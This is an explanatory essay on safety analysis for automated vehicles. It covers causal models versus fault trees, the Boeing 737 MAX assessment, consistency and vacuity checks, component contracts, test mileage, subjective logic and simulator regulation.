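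Suppose a vehicle misses a pedestrian only if both of its sensors do, and each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, the vehicle misses one pedestrian in 10,000. But if all the misses happen in fog, and 10% of encounters are in fog, each sensor misses 10% of the pedestrians there. Even if the sensors fail independently within the fog, the vehicle misses 10% × 10% × 10% of all pedestrians, or one in 1,000. The second sensor therefore provides much less protection than a fault tree that assumes independence would indicate. Analysts can add a common cause such as fog to the tree as a separate event, but this becomes harder when environmental conditions also influence one another.

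In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) modelled a two-sensor driving system with both a fault tree and a causal Bayesian network, which is a graph of causes with a table of probabilities for each variable. The fault tree treats hidden objects, small objects, dense traffic and distant objects as independent conditions. In the network, traffic and the object's size influence whether an object is hidden.

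Analysts often rank basic events by how strongly the probability of system failure responds to each one. Hidden objects rank third of the four conditions in the fault tree, but first when Gansch and colleagues apply the same measure to the network. The higher rank does not show that they are the best target for improvement, because hidden objects tend to come with dense traffic, which also degrades the other sensor, so their score includes some of the traffic's effect. In a fault tree with independent events, observing a condition and setting it lead to the same probability of failure, so analysts can safely read the ranking as causal. When the conditions depend on one another, analysts have to compute the effect of an intervention separately.

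The same paper shows how an engineer can make a system worse by mistaking an association for a cause. A camera detects objects better in bright scenes because bright scenes tend to come with good weather. An engineer who knows only this association might brighten every image before the detector processes it. But if the mix of weather stays the same, brightening raises the share of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%, whereas shifting images towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%. These differences are small and the data are illustrative, so the example shows that an association can suggest the opposite of the true effect, but not how often this happens or how large the error is.

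*Grasping Causality* models a hazard that can arise without any component failing. Rain and freezing temperatures together can produce ice, which reduces the friction between tyres and road and makes the vehicle harder to control. The paper measures the danger by how hard the vehicle has to brake or steer. It proposes checking first whether the model explains when friction drops, then how much the drop raises the danger, and finally whether a countermeasure lowers it. One countermeasure is to keep the vehicle off the road when precipitation and temperature cross certain limits.

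The paper contrasts this with a general rule to keep a minimum distance from other road users. Such a rule would also lower the average danger, but it would not help a vehicle that slides on an empty icy road, and it would keep vehicles needlessly far from parked cars. A causal model gives the engineer a reason to expect a countermeasure to work in situations with the same causes. An operator who cancels trips on icy days is selecting days, not changing the weather, so the records of the remaining days may be enough for that measure.

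A fault tree is therefore often adequate inside the vehicle, where engineers designed the connections and can list them. Gansch and colleagues make the same division and reserve the less restrictive network for the vehicle's surroundings. They prefer to use expert knowledge to choose the network's arrows, but they estimate its probabilities from data because experts judge probabilities less reliably.

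### Structural causal world models

Zou and colleagues propose a single model, called a structural causal world model, that describes the surroundings, the context and the system's internal state in a form that a machine can check. It combines causal dependencies with probabilities and symbolic constraints.

An ODD taxonomy, by comparison, can record that the shuttle may operate in rain, but it has no equation for how rain affects the stopping distance. SOCA, a method for analysing automated driving, represents a traffic situation as a graph of zones and works through the combinations of circumstances in them, so that engineers can derive complete and consistent requirements. This helps a team avoid overlooking a situation, but it does not provide the probability of a collision if visibility drops from 60 to 30 metres.

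The arrows in an ordinary Bayesian network need not run from cause to effect, because one can factorise the same joint distribution in either direction. A causal Bayesian network requires them to run from cause to effect, and it supports interventions. Zou and colleagues mainly add constraints to this kind of network. For the shuttle, a single model could contain the effect of rain on friction, the probability that the controller fails to slow down, and the rule that speed must not exceed 45 km/h in rain. If a new measurement lowered the friction value, engineers could trace which limits depend on that value.

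Zou and colleagues describe the method as domain-independent and illustrate it with hazard analysis and requirement derivation for automated driving. Worked examples can show that engineers can build such a model. A comparison between teams or a test against known accidents would be needed to show that the model reveals hazards that a fault tree and a good list would miss. Several members of the group also work on SAFER-ADS, a project to assess the safety of frontier AI in automated driving. According to the University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025), the project has a £460,000 grant and uses simulated environments.

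In *Causal models for specifying requirements in industrial ML-based software*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2026) held workshops with practitioners, then used causal models alongside written requirements to develop an anomaly detector for power systems. Their initial laboratory results indicate that the trained detector performed better and was more robust. These results are encouraging for component design, but they do not yet justify a safety claim.

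### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. Both aircraft had a function called MCAS, which moved the stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. A high reading from one of the two angle sensors was enough to activate it.

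The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations and examined how Boeing had assessed this function. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. To find out how pilots would respond, Boeing's engineers moved the stabilizer in a flight simulator as fast and for as long as MCAS typically would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column become heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests concerned the pilots' response "regardless of underlying cause".

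On the accident flights, one sensor read higher than the other, by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and about 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one. The false reading activated MCAS, but it also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. In a causal graph, the sensor affects the pilots' response along two paths, one through the stabilizer and one through the alerts. Boeing's engineers set the stabilizer directly in the simulator, which removed the arrow from the sensor to the stabilizer, so the alerts did not go off.

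In the fog example, the manufacturer used an observed rate when it needed the effect of an intervention. Boeing did intervene, but on a variable too far down the causal chain. Its tests measured the response to do(stabilizer moves nose-down), while the safety assessment needed the response to do(sensor reads too high).

Boeing classified the hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". This classification determined how strict the requirements for design, procedures and training were. Boeing based it on the assumption that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off the electric trim.

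The NTSB compared this assumption with three flights. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same false reading in the same aircraft. They switched off the trim after several nose-down movements and landed safely. The next crew countered more than 20 such movements in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew appear to have switched off the trim, but the aircraft was still out of balance, and the flight data suggest the trim was on again shortly before the crash. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said neither accident crew had responded as the manufacturer and the regulator expected. A model with one fixed response to the stabilizer's movement could not have represented all three flights.

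The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts. It did not establish how pilots would have performed in a simulator with the alerts on. It also listed system design, training and earlier experience among the other influences on a crew. Boeing's assumptions followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the company used them for all its models. The NTSB therefore recommended that manufacturers of other airliners consider all the alerts that might accompany a failure.

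Whether a causal graph would have prevented the mistake depends on how much of the aircraft it covered. The stabilizer trim safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not include the alerts, and a graph of the stabilizer alone would probably have omitted them too. To find the second path, engineers had to go upstream to the sensor and then follow its signal into every other system that used it.

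### When several graphs fit the same data

Critics of causal models can object that data rarely single out one graph. If brightness and missed detections are correlated, an arrow in either direction fits the correlation equally well. Without the fog entries, the records in the fog example also fit a network that leaves out fog and in which slow driving itself increases the risk of collision, perhaps because impatient drivers overtake. A vehicle that always drove at 50 km/h would have 1.1 collisions per million km under that network, compared with 2.9 under the network that includes fog.

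An experiment can often decide between such graphs. Gansch and colleagues note that changing the brightness affects detection, but changing the detector's result does not affect the brightness. An experiment on collisions in fog would be harder to justify, because one would expect about 20 collisions in a million kilometres of fog at 50 km/h and 2 over the same distance at the lower speed. Engineers would instead test the mechanisms separately, for example by measuring the sensors' range in a fog chamber and the stopping distance on a track. They would then have to argue that these mechanisms work the same way on the road.

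When no experiment is feasible, a sensitivity analysis shows how wrong the graph would have to be to overturn the claim. Suppose the manufacturer claims that the vehicle will have at most 2 collisions per million km, and the records do not include fog. The claim fails under the formula 1 + 0.095q if q exceeds about 10.5. For that to happen, the journeys on which drivers slowed down would have to be a little over five times as dangerous at 50 km/h as at the lower speed. Engineers can investigate whether that is plausible, and a test in a fog chamber might suggest that it is. In the example, those journeys are ten times as dangerous at 50 km/h, so the claim is false.

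The engineers do not need to find the one correct graph if the safety case shows that the harm stays within its limit under every graph that the evidence leaves open. For example, if the limit were 3 collisions per million km, the claim would hold on both networks, and the dispute about the arrows would not affect the decision.

This reply covers only the causal graphs that somebody has thought of, and an experiment can reveal only the influences present in it. In 2016, after Boeing decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator and its classification stayed the same. The tests still left out the faulty sensor, so repeating them could not reveal the missing alerts.

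## Internal coherence of the model

A world model usually combines entries from several people. For example, a test crew might supply friction values, an analyst the weather conditions and a supplier the failure rates. Each entry can look reasonable even when they cannot all be true. In a coherent model, all the constraints can hold at once, and the probabilities, units and time scales agree. Engineers also use separate models for hazard analysis, simulation, monitoring and the safety case, and a term must have the same meaning in all of them. According to *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024), ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, already covers part of this by prohibiting contradictions within and between requirements.

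### A contradiction about icy roads

Suppose a second town, with rougher asphalt, buys the same shuttle and plans to run it in winter. Its model contains three statements:

1. Friction on the route is always at least 0.5.
2. The declared context includes wet roads at −10 °C.
3. On wet roads below 0 °C, friction is at most 0.2.

A shuttle model combines assumptions from the test crew's autumn measurements, the operator and a tyre laboratory. The team wants to verify that the shuttle, at its wet-road limit of 45 km/h, always stops within 30 metres, the distance at which its sensors register a pedestrian. A verification program looks for a counterexample among the states that the model allows. The assumptions require the friction coefficient on a wet road at −10 °C to be both at least 0.5 and at most 0.2, so the model contains no such state for the program to check. The program finds no counterexample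 and reports that the property holds throughout the declared context, although the shuttle needs about 46 metres to stop on a real road with a friction coefficient of 0.2.

The same program would also confirm that the shuttle needs 500 metres to stop on icy roads, or one metre, because the model has no icy-road states and any statement about states that do not exist is true. The results for dry roads are still sound, which makes the error harder to notice. Other contradictions rule out every state in the model. If one file sets the brake delay to 0.5 seconds and another sets it to 0.6, no state satisfies both, and every safety property passes in all weather conditions.

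### Satisfiability and vacuity checks

A satisfiability check looks for at least one set of values that meets all the constraints. Programs called solvers do this automatically. If the engineer checks only the two friction rules, the solver will find a solution, such as a dry road at 10 °C with friction at 0.7. The contradiction appears only when the engineer adds "wet" and "−10 °C" as constraints. The team therefore has to repeat the check for each combination of conditions that the context is supposed to include.

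*Consistency Checking of Functional Requirements* (Vuotto, 2018) adds a search for the smallest set of requirements that causes an inconsistency. For the icy road, that set contains all three statements, because dropping any one removes the contradiction. The solver cannot show which one is wrong. The team can take icy roads out of the context, which narrows the safety claim, or lower the friction minimum to 0.2. With the lower minimum, the program finds the 46-metre stop, and the team has to reduce the speed limit on icy roads to about 35 km/h.

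A vacuity check tests whether a property that passed verification did so for the wrong reason. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which is true of any system that never generates a request. In the simplest case, the engineer replaces the suspect part of the property with something false and runs the verification again. For the shuttle, "on wet roads below zero, the shuttle stops within 30 metres" becomes "on wet roads below zero, 1 equals 2". If this also passes, the original result did not depend on the stopping distance.

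Gurfinkel and Chechik quote researchers at IBM who reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. The researchers said these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. The figure is old and comes from chip design, so it is not an estimate for driving models. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that vacuity checking has since become a standard step in commercial model checkers. Some specifications are vacuous whatever the system does. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives a test for these that engineers can run before building anything.

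Careful reading is a poor substitute for such checks. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, used AI to translate a reference work on mathematical functions into the proof language Lean. In one case, an AI judge accepted the formal statement as faithful to the original, but a review of the proof found that two of the statement's hypotheses contradicted each other. Their software now checks for this by replacing a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still succeeds, the most likely cause is a contradiction among the hypotheses.

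A specification can also be empty without containing a contradiction. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) gives the example of a condition defined as always true. If the shuttle's specification counts every gap to a pedestrian as safe, the shuttle will meet the safe-gap requirement however close it gets. A satisfiability check can't find this problem, because nothing in the specification conflicts.

Timing requirements need a stricter check. Suppose the shuttle must hold its brakes for at least three seconds after it detects a pedestrian, and must release them within one second if it has stopped on a tram crossing. On a quiet journey neither rule applies, so the two are jointly satisfiable. But if the shuttle stops on the crossing just as it detects a pedestrian, it will inevitably break one of the rules, though it has not done so yet. In *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency*,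 Jéron, Markey and colleagues (2020) study a condition that rules this out by requiring that some requirement has already been violated whenever a violation has become inevitable. Checking this condition takes a lot of computation even for small examples. Comparing requirements in pairs takes less, but a set can pass that check and still be inconsistent as a whole.

### Probabilities, units and time scales

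In the original shuttle model, the controller wrongly stays at 50 km/h in 2% of all encounters. If the safety case gives the overall probability of this fault as 0.5%, no set of encounters can produce both figures.

Mixed units can be harder to notice, because each number may look plausible. Suppose visibility is 30 metres, but the sensors report it in feet, as 98, and the controller reads this as 98 metres. The controller then keeps the shuttle at 50 km/h in rain, although the shuttle needs 31.5 metres to stop on the most slippery surface.

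A model can be accurate at one time scale and misleading at another. Suppose the runtime monitor averages friction over five seconds, during which the shuttle covers 62.5 metres at 45 km/h. If 20 of those metres are covered in wet leaves with a friction coefficient of 0.2 and the rest has 0.5, the average is just over 0.4. The stopping calculation assumes 0.4, so the monitor raises no alarm, but the stopping distance depends on the friction where the shuttle brakes. Similarly, in the driving simulator CARLA, speeds that should stay constant begin to deviate once the physics step exceeds 0.01 seconds, according to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*. Lengthening the step to save computing time may therefore change the results.

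### The same word in four models

The inconsistency between models that Zou warns about can affect even a simple term. For the shuttle, "wet road" might have these meanings:

| Model | Meaning of "wet road" | Friction |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | water on the asphalt | 0.4 |
| Simulator | rain and puddles in the camera image | 0.7 |
| Runtime monitor | wipers on for more than a minute | not measured |
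| Safety case | "rain" in the declared context | not stated |

The simulator's entry is realistic. CARLA's *1st. World and client* states that weather changes affect only the camera images, not the physics. The documentation of Scenic, a language for describing driving scenarios, says the same about rain and puddles. Unless the team lowers the friction separately, a shuttle at 50 km/h in simulated rain stops in 21 metres, as it would on a dry road, and so passes a test that it would fail on the most slippery wet surface.

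Each of the four models can be free of contradictions, so checking them separately will not reveal that their values for friction on wet roads conflict. Once someone has established that the four entries are meant to describe the same road, the team can give the models a shared friction variable, and a solver can then find the contradiction between 0.4 and 0.7.

### Fitting the parts together

Engineers often build a model from parts that different teams have analysed. An assume-guarantee contract states what must be true of a part's surroundings and what the part guarantees if those assumptions hold. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares such contracts to component datasheets. The parts fit together only if another part or the declared context guarantees each assumption.

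The shuttle's sensors and brakes might have these contracts:

- **Sensors:** if the rain is no heavier than the declared context allows, they register a pedestrian at 30 metres or more.
- **Brakes:** if the sensors register the pedestrian at 27 metres or more, the speed is at most 45 km/h and friction is at least 0.4, the shuttle stops in time.

These match, because 30 metres is more than 27. The speed controller has to guarantee the speed, and the declared context has to guarantee the friction by excluding ice and wet leaves. If the operator buys cheaper sensors that guarantee only 25 metres, the sensors and the brakes both still fulfil their contracts, but the shuttle needs about 26 metres to stop. Neither supplier has made a mistake, and testing either part alone would not reveal the problem.

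Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, present a tool that works out the contract for a combination of parts. If the parts have assumptions A and A′ and guarantees G and G′, the combined contract is:

- **Assumption:** (A ∧ A′) ∨ (A ∧ ¬G) ∨ (A′ ∧ ¬G′)
- **Guarantee:** (G ∨ ¬A) ∧ (G′ ∨ ¬A′)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The combined guarantee is that each part meets its guarantee whenever its own assumption holds. The combined assumption is normally that both A and A′ hold, and its other two terms cover cases in which a part has broken its contract. The tool then uses the guarantee of one part to remove assumptions from the other. With the original sensors, the shuttle's combined contract no longer assumes the 27 metres, but it still assumes the limits on rain, speed and friction. The speed controller and the declared context have to provide those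 limits.

Assumptions are more dangerous when two parts each assume something about the other's output. Suppose the sensors reliably recognise rain only up to 45 km/h, and the controller keeps to 45 km/h only if the sensors report rain. A shuttle that enters a shower at 50 km/h may not recognise the rain, and so may not slow down. Both parts still fulfil their contracts, because neither assumption holds. Incer and colleagues do not allow their tool to combine parts that depend on each other in this way. A single contract can also fail to rule anything out. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (2024) calls a contract incompatible if no environment can satisfy its assumptions. Any brake would fulfil such a contract, even one that never engages.

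Contracts can also hold with a stated probability. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes such contracts for AI agents that plan with a language model. One layer checks the plan against the user's intentions and rules, the next checks that the agent is within its operational design domain, and the last controls its movements. Each layer's guarantee has to satisfy the next layer's assumption, so leaving the domain invalidates every guarantee downstream. If each of the three layers fails in at most one case in 100,000, the whole system fails in at most three in 100,000, whether or not the failures are independent. That bound would be too weak to support the shuttle's claim of one collision in 100,000 encounters.

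### What a tool can check in a context description

The declared context is part of the model, and software can check it if it is in a suitable format. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets requirements for the hierarchy of terms in an operational design domain and for the format of its definition. *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025) gives guidance on applying that standard. *OpenODD* (ASAM, 2025) supplies a data model with rules for including and excluding conditions, which engineers can write as structured text or tables.

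In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) use Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Their template limits speed to 30, so the software rejects a description with a speed limit of 31. The template also requires each description to specify driving on either the right or the left, and it can make one condition depend on another, such as requiring a minimum lane width if there are trucks.

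*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) translates descriptions of operating contexts into logic so that a solver can check whether a description contradicts itself and whether a given situation falls within it. In the paper's example, a parking assistant supports curved spaces longer than 12 metres, unless the surface has puddles or snow and the space is also on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The solver correctly excludes a 13-metre curved space on a snowy shoulder.

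These exclusions matter because a list of separate ranges can admit combinations that nobody intended. Whoever entered −10 °C for the second town may have been thinking of dry winter days, but the list also allows wet roads, so it includes ice. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that one otherwise very detailed framework cannot handle constraints on combinations of parameters.

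Even a tool that handles combinations would accept the second town's context, because "wet roads" and "−10 °C" conflict only when combined with the two statements about friction. A context description, unlike a structural causal world model, does not link conditions to behaviour. People must also still determine what the terms mean. Skoglund and colleagues describe the translation between their code and the standard's terms as delicate, and they leave checks during operation and comparisons between descriptions to future work.

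### A coherent model that is false

The second town could also remove its contradiction by deleting the tyre laboratory's entry. Friction on icy roads would then be at least 0.5, as it is everywhere else in the model. The satisfiability check would pass because the model would allow icy roads, and the vacuity check would pass because the result would depend on the stopping distance. All four models could use the same value, in the same units. The verification program would give the shuttle a maximum stopping distance of about 22 metres from 45 km/h, less than half the real distance on ice.

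Coherence is therefore necessary for a safety claim, at least within the declared context, because a contradiction means that at least one statement is wrong. Consistent statements can still be false, however, so coherence is not sufficient. The town has to measure friction on a frozen road to find out whether the statements are true.

### Keeping models that disagree

Engineers sometimes have good reasons to keep models that contradict each other. On the original route, where wet friction varies between 0.4 and 0.6, the claim about pedestrians must be checked at 0.4 and the claim about the car behind at 0.6. If one proof assumed both values for the same road at the same moment, no state could satisfy the model, so every claim would pass trivially.

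The disagreement disappears if the team states a range from 0.4 to 0.6 and proves each claim at the end of the range least favourable to that claim. Both conclusions then hold across the whole range, so the safety case can use them together.

Other differences reflect separate concerns about the same component, which contract theory calls viewpoints. Incer and colleagues use one operation for viewpoints that need not hold at the same time and another for those that must. The shuttle's summer and winter rules can set different speeds because they never apply together, but its passenger comfort and emergency braking rules must hold at the same time. If a comfort rule limits deceleration to 2 metres per second squared at all times, the shuttle needs about 45 metres to stop from 45 km/h, so no controller can satisfy both the rule and the 30-metre requirement. The team then has to exempt emergencies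 from the comfort rule or lower the speed.

Bensalem and colleagues regard using different verification methods and formalisms in different layers as an advantage, since no single model suits every layer. This is reasonable as long as the layers agree on the quantities that pass between them. For example, a simulator that renders rain but models the road as dry may be a good test of whether the camera recognises a pedestrian through the rain. The team can keep it for that test, provided the safety case uses no stopping distances from the same runs.

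## Evidence for each part of the model

Friction on the second town's frozen roads is not the only entry that needs checking against the world. Each variable, causal link, parameter and probability needs a source outside the model, and a test that could have shown it to be wrong. For the shuttle, a reviewer might get these answers:

| Part of the model | Source | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
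| Braking distance grows with the square of speed | laws of motion | track stops that follow another curve |
| Friction of 0.4 in rain | measurements on the route | a lower reading on any wet stretch |
| Rain shortens the sensors' range | trials with and without water spray | the same range in both |
| Rain in 20% of encounters | operating logs | a different share in next year's logs |
| Rain does not lengthen the brake delay | an engineer's judgement | a longer delay with wet brakes |

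The last row covers an arrow that the model leaves out. It needs evidence as much as the other rows do, but it is easy to overlook because it isn't in the model.

### What each kind of evidence can support

Physical law is the best support for the form of an equation. The braking term follows from mechanics, so engineers can use it at speeds they have not tested, as long as friction stays constant during the stop. (In deep water friction changes, because tyres begin to float as speed rises.) But mechanics gives no friction value for the town's asphalt.

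That value has to come from an experiment. Experiments can also support a causal arrow, because the crew changes one condition and holds the others fixed. The result applies to the conditions the crew set up, so a test of a new tyre on a flat track is weak evidence about a worn tyre on cobbles. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) note that proving grounds can reproduce rare traffic events but greatly simplify the surroundings.

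Field data can show how often it rains and whether leaves fall on rainy days, which experiments do not show. However, logs alone may not identify the effect of an action that nobody took. The frequencies can also depend on the vehicle. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) raise this problem in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, about a method that uses human driving to estimate how often an automated vehicle will meet each kind of situation. If pedestrians learn that the shuttle always stops, more of them may step out in front of it, and last year's count would then be too low.

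Expert judgement is hardest to avoid when deciding which variables and arrows to include, since nobody measures a variable they haven't thought of. Expert judgement is much less reliable for small probabilities. An engineer may know that wet brakes sometimes respond late but not whether this happens in one stop in 40,000 or one in 400,000. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without a component failing, allows expert knowledge of similar systems to reduce the amount of test driving. Bayesian statistics represents such knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution chosen before the data come in. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard way to turn expert knowledge into a prior. Until there is one, they recommend a prior that favours no value, partly because small software changes can make experience with an earlier system unrepresentative.

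### Why the building data cannot validate the model

Suppose the crew measured friction at 20 wet spots on the route and put the lowest reading, 0.4, into the model. If the team then checks the model against the same 20 readings, it will find none below 0.4. The model is certain to pass this check, so passing provides no support.

New readings could contradict the model. If the crew picks all its spots at random, the chance that a 21st is more slippery than any of the first 20 is one in 21, or about 5%. Measuring 59 spots would give 95% confidence that at most 5% of the route is more slippery than the lowest reading. Neither result applies to November if the crew took every reading in July. Setting aside half of the July readings for validation would not help, because neither half includes readings on wet leaves. Validation data have to be independent of the data used to build the model in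 whatever respect the model might be wrong.

Checking a model's probabilities can also fail to reveal a missing variable. A model is well calibrated if about 2% of the cases to which it assigns a 2% risk end in a collision. Suppose leaves cover the road in a tenth of encounters, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian in 20% of those and in none of the others. A model that omits leaves can assign a 2% risk to every encounter and be perfectly calibrated over the year. In a week when leaves cover the whole route, the real risk is ten times the predicted risk. Recalibrating on the same records would give the same 2%, because the model has no variable that distinguishes the two kinds of encounter. Ma and colleagues extend this point to omitted relations and incorrect structure, and conclude that anyone who relies on the model must be able to see its boundaries.

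### Testing by mileage

Counting collisions on a long test drive seems to avoid these difficulties, because it needs no model of friction or leaves. Suppose the accepted rate, A, is one collision per 3.85 million km. If collisions occur independently and at a constant rate per kilometre, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of driving τ kilometres without one is e^(−Aτ). For 95% confidence, a vehicle that only just reaches the accepted rate must have no more than a 5% chance of getting through the test:

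e^(−Aτ) = 0.05, so τ = −ln(0.05) / A ≈ 3.0 × 3.85 million km ≈ 11.5 million km

One vehicle averaging 50 km/h would need 26 years of nonstop driving to cover 11.5 million km. The vehicle fails the test if it has a single collision. The team can't then keep driving until the average improves, because each extension gives an unsafe vehicle another chance to pass. The team could decide in advance to allow one collision, but the required distance would rise to about 18 million km. Even a vehicle ten times as safe as required has about a one in four chance of failing the zero-collision test.

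The calculation also assumes that the test drive contains the same mix of conditions as later operation. A vehicle might have 0.05 collisions per million km in clear air and 3 in fog. If fog covers 10% of the distance in operation, the overall rate is 0.345 per million km, or one collision per 2.9 million km, which is worse than the accepted rate. This vehicle has a 2% chance of passing a test with 10% fog, but a 28% chance if fog makes up only 2% of the test distance. So even a test that seems to need no model depends on a claim about the weather. It also depends on the vehicle staying the same, because a software update can change its behaviour enough to make the kilometres already driven poor evidence.

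Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance and found none free of substantial shortcomings. One of them suits a causal model well because it splits the collision rate in two:

collisions per km = encounters per km × probability of a collision per encounter

The team can estimate each factor by a different method. Suppose field data show, with 97.5% confidence, that the vehicle meets a pedestrian in its lane at most once per 1,000 km. The accepted probability of a collision per encounter is then one in 3,850. Showing this with 97.5% confidence takes about 14,200 encounters without a collision, and the two results together hold with at least 95% confidence. This is more than the roughly 11,500 encounters the vehicle would have had in 11.5 million km, but the team can stage them on a track or in a simulator if it can show that the staged encounters are like the real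 ones.

### What 40,000 tests are worth

A large test set can therefore produce a precise result and still leave doubt about whether the result applies. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, propose a way to quantify that doubt. Suppose a learned component passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, so its recall, the share of relevant objects it detects, is 99.5%. A check of 1,000 labels in the test data finds three wrong. The team also asserts, without support, that the data represent the operating conditions.

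The method is subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, with a sum of 1. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, set out the formulas. With r successes and s failures:

- b = r / (r + s + 2)
- d = s / (r + s + 2)
- u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The expected value is b + u/2, which treats the uncertain part as equally likely to go either way. The next step, trust discounting, multiplies the belief and disbelief in the test result by the belief in whatever that result relies on. Everything this removes becomes uncertainty. If an engineer enters the unsupported assertion as a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01, the expected recall falls from 99.5% to 98.76%:

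| Evidence included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.50% |
| With the label check | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% |
| With representativeness | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% |

The lower confidence bound falls much further than the expected recall. The opinion in the bottom row is as uncertain as one based on about 131 tests, and its 95% interval starts near 96.3%, compared with 99.4% for the test results alone. The expected recall would still meet a 98% safety requirement, but the lower bound no longer would. Ten times as many tests with the same pass rate would leave the expected recall at 98.76%, because the doubt is now about the labels and the choice of test cases.

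The result depends heavily on the belief assigned to the assertion. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces expected recall from 98.76% to 94.3%, and neither belief value is based on a measurement. The 98.76% is also not an estimate of recall in fog, which could be 60% if the test data contained no fog. *CUBICS* (2026) addresses this by estimating performance separately for different situations. Herd and Burton acknowledge that somebody still has to check empirically how well such distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty. The calculation is most useful for showing where further evidence would help, and here an audit of the test data would help more than another 40,000 tests.

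Subjective logic can also handle assumptions that may fail in operation. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, combine confidence that a system works when its assumptions hold with confidence that it copes when they don't. To illustrate with ordinary probabilities, suppose the assumptions hold in 95% of cases, and the system works in 99.9% of those cases and in half of the rest. It then fails in about 2.6% of all cases. Almost all of those failures occur when an assumption is false, so raising the 99.9% would barely reduce the overall failure rate.

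### Arguing against the model

Some doubts cannot be expressed as numbers, and people who have built a model tend to look for evidence in its favour. Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach to safety cases, counters this by recording doubts as part of the argument. Each recorded doubt, called a defeater, can concern a claim ("friction on this route falls below 0.4") or the step from the evidence to the claim ("the crew took all its readings in summer"). The team then builds a small argument to confirm or refute the defeater, and a reviewer can challenge that argument in turn.

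For the shuttle, a reviewer might object that the summer readings miss wet leaves. The team replies that there are no trees where pedestrians cross. The reviewer answers that leaves blow in from the park, and the crew goes out in November and measures 0.2. The first objection therefore stands, and the team has to lower the speed limit or exclude leaf-covered roads from the declared context. If the November reading had been 0.5, the team would have kept both the objection and the measurement that answered it in the safety case, so the next reviewer would not have to repeat the exchange.

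Some engineers measure confidence by the share of defeaters they have eliminated, so eliminating three out of five gives a score of 3/5. Herd and Burton warn that this score expresses the relative strength of an argument, so it does not mean 60% confidence and cannot be combined with measured rates. One remaining defeater may also be enough to invalidate the claim, as the leaves do here.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes the safety case of Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. Besides test results, Waymo's approach calls for a justification that the acceptance criteria are sufficient and that the methods for evaluating them are credible. A reviewer can therefore dispute the simulator without disputing the scores it produced. Neither approach can record a doubt that nobody has raised, so having reviewers who did not build the model helps.

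### What regulators ask of a simulator

Regulators have made part of this scrutiny a condition of approval. The UN forum voted for its global rules on 24 June 2026, and *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives January 2027 as the date they take effect. According to a notification from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, on 28 July. It will count as adopted unless enough parties to the underlying agreement object within six months of the notification, a period that had not ended by early December 2026.

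The draft covers the approval of vehicles from small passenger pods to buses and lorries. A parallel UN text, a Global Technical Regulation, requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing, document a safety case and monitor vehicles after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Combining these tests helps check a simulator, because a manufacturer can run the same stop in the simulator and on a wet track. The comparison would reveal whether the simulator adds rain to the camera images without changing how the vehicle brakes.

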